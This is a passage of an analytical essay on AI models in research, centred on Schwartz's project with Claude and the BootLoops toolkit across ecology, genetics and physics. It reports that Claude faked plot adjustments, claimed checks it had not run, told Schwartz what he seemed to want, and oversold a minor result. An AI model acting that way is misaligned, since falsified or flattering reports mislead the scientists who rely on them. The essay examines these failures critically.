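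His forecast was too cautious, but the distinction may still apply to work other than proving stated theorems. In a lecture in the summer of 2026, Tao urged mathematicians to put less value on being first and more on explaining results. People also chose all the problems discussed here, so these results don't test whether a model can notice an important question that nobody has asked.

### What the models learned from

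The models behind these proofs almost certainly learned in other ways besides reading what specialists wrote, so the proofs don't show that reading alone is enough to exceed specialists. OpenAI describes the unit distance model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics. Since 2024, the company has said that it trains its reasoning models by reinforcement learning, a form of outcome training in which developers commonly use mathematics problems. OpenAI hasn't published the training details for this model, so nobody outside the company can say how much each kind of training contributed.

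Imitation training probably supplied most of the ingredients, since a model is far more likely to have read about class field towers than to have reinvented them. The patience and doubt are harder to explain by imitation. Mathematicians' papers and conversations mostly treated Erdős's conjecture as true, so a model that only copied their judgments should have shared that belief. Outcome training rewards a model for abandoning a popular belief when that leads to a correct answer. This fits Patel's reply to Sanderson that training can encourage links few people would write down.

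A direct test would give the unit distance problem to two other versions of the model, with the same computing budget. One would be trained only to predict text, and the other would have the full outcome training but no algebraic number theory in its training data. If both failed, the proof probably depended on breadth and outcome training together. If the first succeeded, training to predict text would be enough, at least for this problem. Neither experiment has been published.

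The distinction matters most in fields such as medicine, where training on outcomes is slow and expensive. There, a model would have to rely much more on what specialists have written, or on habits of reasoning it learned in mathematics and programming.

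## Case report: one calculation toolkit applied across many sciences

Mathematics can also help in fields where experiments are slow, because some calculations in ecology, genetics and economics have the same form as ones that physicists already know how to solve. In 2026, Matthew Schwartz, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, spent three months looking for such cases with Anthropic's model Claude. DeepTech's *哈佛物理教授用Claude三个月横扫18个领域36个难题后，他总结出了一套可复现的AI科研框架* (2026), a detailed Chinese-language summary of his account, reports that he and 19 collaborators began with about 400 candidate problems and finished 36 manuscripts in 18 fields.

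Anthropic funded the project and published Schwartz's account of it, though Schwartz (2026) notes in *BootLoops* that the company does not endorse the results. His main finding, reported in *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), is that the connections Claude found were "often technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first", and that experts had to steer the work towards questions their fields cared about. This finding is easier to believe because it is not very flattering to Claude.

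### How the search worked

Schwartz had tried another approach earlier in the year, which he describes in *Vibe Physics*. He supervised an older version of Claude through a particle physics calculation as if it were a graduate student. The work took two weeks instead of the usual year, but Claude adjusted plots to make them look right and reported checks that it had not done. Its most serious error was copying the paper's central formula from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz needed hours to confirm that it was wrong, even though this was his own field.

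For the new project, he looked for problems he calls "Claude-shaped", in which one field is stuck on a calculation and another has a method that would solve it, but hardly anyone knows both. In 1989, Davies listed such borrowed solutions as one form of hidden knowledge.

Schwartz also changed how Claude worked by giving it BootLoops, a collection of more than 50 programs that a language model can run and extend. Claude chooses the method and writes new programs where necessary, but the programs compute every number. The collection began with Feynman integrals, which physicists use to predict what happens when particles collide. Schwartz accepts a formula for one of these integrals only if it agrees with a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to find it. He and Claude found formulas for 30 integrals, 15 of which apparently nobody had computed before.

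This test makes it very hard for a model to fake a result, but it doesn't show whether the result matters. Even in physics, Claude needed guidance on which results matter. DeepTech reports that Claude kept to the simplest class of functions until Schwartz pushed it to try a harder one.

### The same integral in physics and statistics

Suppose a coin lands heads 8 times in 10 tosses, and someone wants to know whether it is fair. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1024. If the coin's chance of heads, *x*, could equally well be anything from 0 to 1, one has to average over all the possibilities:

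$$\int_0^1 x^8(1-x)^2\,dx=\frac{1}{495}$$

The sequence is therefore about 2.1 times as probable under the second hypothesis, which weakly supports the idea that the coin is biased. Statisticians call this kind of average the "evidence" for a hypothesis. More complicated models replace *x* and 1 − *x* with longer polynomials, but the evidence is still an integral of polynomials, each raised to the number of times the corresponding outcome occurred.

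Many Feynman integrals have the same form as the statistical integrals, except that their powers come from the lines in a diagram of a particle collision. Physicists can efficiently reduce thousands of Feynman integrals to a few basic ones, and the same methods work on the statistical integrals.

DeepTech credits Claude with alerting Schwartz to the match, but some specialists already knew of related links. Algebraic statisticians had computed small evidence integrals exactly by 2009, and in 2021 the mathematicians Bernd Sturmfels and Simon Telen published a paper relating particle scattering to the statistics of count data. Schwartz writes that no single ingredient of the toolkit is new. Claude's contribution was mostly to apply a little-used connection in fields where it was unknown.

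One of those fields was phylogenetics, in which biologists work out species' family trees from their DNA. They compare possible trees by their evidence, which they usually estimate by random sampling, with error bars that are also estimates. For four species and simple models of mutation, BootLoops gives the evidence as an exact fraction. It can also show that two trees are exactly tied, which sampling can't do. But the computation required rises steeply with the number of species, and biologists often want trees of dozens or hundreds. The exact values may be most useful for checking the sampling methods on small cases. Paul Lewis, who helped develop one of those methods, is a co-author of this work.

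### The forest on Barro Colorado Island

The ecology project is the clearest example of a correct but unimportant result. In 2001, the ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed a "neutral" theory of biodiversity, which assumes that trees of every species have the same chances of dying and reproducing, so luck alone determines which species become common and which disappear. The high diversity of the forest on Barro Colorado Island, in the Panama Canal, had inspired the idea. The assumption is obviously too simple, but *Neutral theory and community ecology* (Chave, 2004) found that the theory predicts many of the basic patterns of biodiversity.

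In 2005, Rampal Etienne published a formula for the probability that the theory gives to a particular census. It has two unknowns: θ, which measures the diversity of the surrounding region, and *I*, which measures how readily seeds arrive from there. Every tree in the plot descends from some immigrant. Two trees belong to different species only if they descend from different immigrants, and those immigrants were of different species:

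$$P(\text{different species})=\frac{I}{I+1}\times\frac{\theta}{\theta+1}$$

If *I* is 9 and θ is 4, for example, the probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. For a plot with *J* trees of *S* species, one has to add up the cases for every possible number of immigrants *A*:

$$P(\text{census})=\frac{J!}{\prod_i n_i\,\prod_j \Phi_j!}\;\frac{\theta^S}{(I)_J}\sum_{A=S}^{J}K_A\,\frac{I^A}{(\theta)_A}$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of trees of species $i$, $\Phi_j$ is the number of species with exactly $j$ trees, and $(x)_k$ means $x(x+1)\cdots(x+k-1)$. $K_A$ is a weighted count of the ways the trees could descend from $A$ immigrants.

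$K_A$ takes the most computation. A species with 100 trees could descend from any number of immigrants between 1 and 100, so 100 such species allow 10²⁰⁰ combinations. A program can avoid listing them all by adding one species at a time and keeping only the totals. But the full census of the island's plot records more than 200,000 stems, and the simplest version of this method would need around 20 billion multiplications. The calculation also involves numbers too large for a computer's standard number format. Even a species with 200 trees requires 199!, which has 373 digits.

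Ecologists fitted Etienne's formula to the plot's roughly 21,000 larger trees in the 2000s, so DeepTech's claim that nobody had solved the equation on large real datasets for 20 years is too strong. Schwartz makes the weaker claim that ecologists usually approximate the probability by simulation, although an exact recurrence links its values for different species counts.

Etienne's formula describes a single census, but researchers have counted the plot's trees repeatedly since the 1980s, so they can also test how fast the forest changes. Luck alone causes some change. If a species has 1,000 trees, and 10% of the forest's trees die and are replaced at random between two censuses, the species will typically gain or lose about 14 trees. If most species of that size gained or lost 60, luck would be a poor explanation. According to DeepTech, Claude calculated that the mix of species on the island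 was changing 4.5 times as fast as neutral theory allows.

Schwartz took this result to James O'Dwyer, a plant biologist at the University of Illinois and an expert on neutral theory. O'Dwyer admired the calculation but said that most ecologists wouldn't be very interested, because they already knew that real forests aren't neutral. Even ecologists who think the theory describes species abundance often accept that it doesn't describe how forests change.

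An exact answer also added little here. An approximation off by 20% would have put the rate between 3.6 and 5.4 times the limit, and ecologists would have drawn the same conclusion.

O'Dwyer suggested subtracting the change that chance would produce and studying the rest, since it reflects competition and differences between species. The collaborators then built a simple model of how trees live and die. DeepTech reports that the model fits the measurements closely and that they are trying to extend it to other forests.

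### Two attempts in population genetics

Claude's first result in population genetics was weaker. It found an exact solution to a 1992 formula that describes how natural selection affects the frequency of mutations. Standard programs become inaccurate when selection is strong and samples are large. Claude applied its solution to the protein-coding DNA of about 730,000 people and presented the outcome as a major advance.

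Schwartz couldn't tell whether it was. When Claude claimed a breakthrough in physics, he could immediately see whether it was real, and often it was nonsense, but in other fields he had no basis for disagreeing. He wrote to three biologists and eventually brought in a Harvard colleague, Michael Desai, who approved of the mathematics but saw limited scientific value in the question. The solution may still have a modest use. Schwartz proposes using the exact values to check where the standard programs can be trusted.

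Desai suggested looking instead at how mutations close together on the same chromosome are related. The new study covered 5.7 billion pairs of neighbouring mutations in the genomes of 113 Gambians. The pairs departed from the standard model of ancestry. Gene conversion, in which a cell copies a short piece of DNA from one chromosome over the matching piece on another, could explain about 95% of the departure. DeepTech says this matters because nearly all the classic analyses of linked mutations ignored gene conversion. Geneticists have argued since about 2001 that gene conversion affects neighbouring mutations, so the study's advance is probably in measuring the size of that effect. This result seems more useful than the first, though it answers a question that Desai chose.

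Not all of the projects crossed fields in this way. In one, Schwartz and two economists used Claude to rerun the published code of 4,452 economics papers, and found at least one number that didn't match in 3,460 of them. Mismatches can come from errors in translating the code as well as from errors in the original papers. This project depended much more on Claude's capacity for repetitive work than on its breadth of knowledge, so the total of 36 manuscripts is a poor measure of how many useful connections Claude found.

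### Taste, unwritten knowledge or a narrow tool?

The tool's purpose explains part of the pattern. BootLoops is good at finding questions that have exact answers, but for many of them an approximate answer would be enough. It works best on questions that people have already asked and whose answers depend on exact calculation. For example, American law limits ozone in outdoor air to 70 parts per billion. The official calculation drops digits at several steps, so the last digit can determine whether a site near the limit complies.

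A problem about random walks, open since 1939, is another good match. The problem is to find a formula for an integral that determines how likely a walker on a cubic grid is to return to its starting point when it steps along the three axes at different rates. Mathematicians had hoped for a product of two functions called elliptic integrals. Each satisfies a differential equation of order 2, so their product satisfies one of order 4. Schwartz reports a proof that the simplest equation for the walk has order 5 and can't be broken down into simpler ones, so no such formula exists in general. The proof used a program written for Feynman integrals. As with the unit distance problem, mathematicians already wanted the answer, so nobody had to judge whether it would interest them.

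A narrow tool limits which results a model can get, but it doesn't stop the model from recognising that a result is minor. So the tool's narrowness doesn't explain why Claude presented the first genetics result as a major advance.

Claude may instead have lacked knowledge that specialists share but seldom write down. Something like this seems to have happened in a separate project that used Claude to find errors in astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) describes how the astrophysicist Paul Torrey checked a few of the 872 "major errors" reported in that project. One reported error relied heavily on a particular way of calibrating measurements, which astrophysicists generally avoid because they know that individual calibrations are uncertain. Torrey concluded that the paper's claim was perhaps generous but not an error.

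This explanation fits the ecology case less well, because the relevant knowledge had been published. Chave reviewed evidence against neutral theory in 2004. Quanta Magazine's *The Key to Species Diversity May Be in Their Similarities* (2023) describes O'Dwyer's earlier work on how species' lifespans and numbers of offspring allow competitors to coexist. He later suggested a similar direction to Schwartz. A model trained on this literature had enough information to predict the shrug, and perhaps O'Dwyer's suggestion too.

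That leaves poor research taste as the most likely reason Claude overrated its results. Claude had almost certainly read far more ecology than Schwartz, yet it chose a question much as an outsider would. Knowing a field's literature evidently doesn't guarantee good judgment about what to do in it. But Claude may have overrated the results partly because it was eager to please. In the earlier physics project, Schwartz found that under pressure Claude would give the answer he seemed to want. Even a model with good judgment might exaggerate a result to an enthusiastic user.

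The original list of 400 problems could help distinguish between these explanations. Specialists could rate each problem's importance before seeing any results, and Claude could rate the same problems without the toolkit and without knowing who had proposed them. If its ratings agreed with the specialists', its taste would be adequate, and the toolkit or a tendency to please would be a better explanation. If they agreed only after Claude had read transcripts of specialists discussing their field, then it had mainly lacked unwritten knowledge.

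Specialists' ratings aren't a perfect standard either, since scientists tend to favour ideas close to their own. O'Dwyer steered the project towards a subject he had studied for years, and both he and Desai became Schwartz's collaborators. They are probably right that the new questions matter more, but their judgment would be more convincing if ecologists and geneticists outside the project built on the results.
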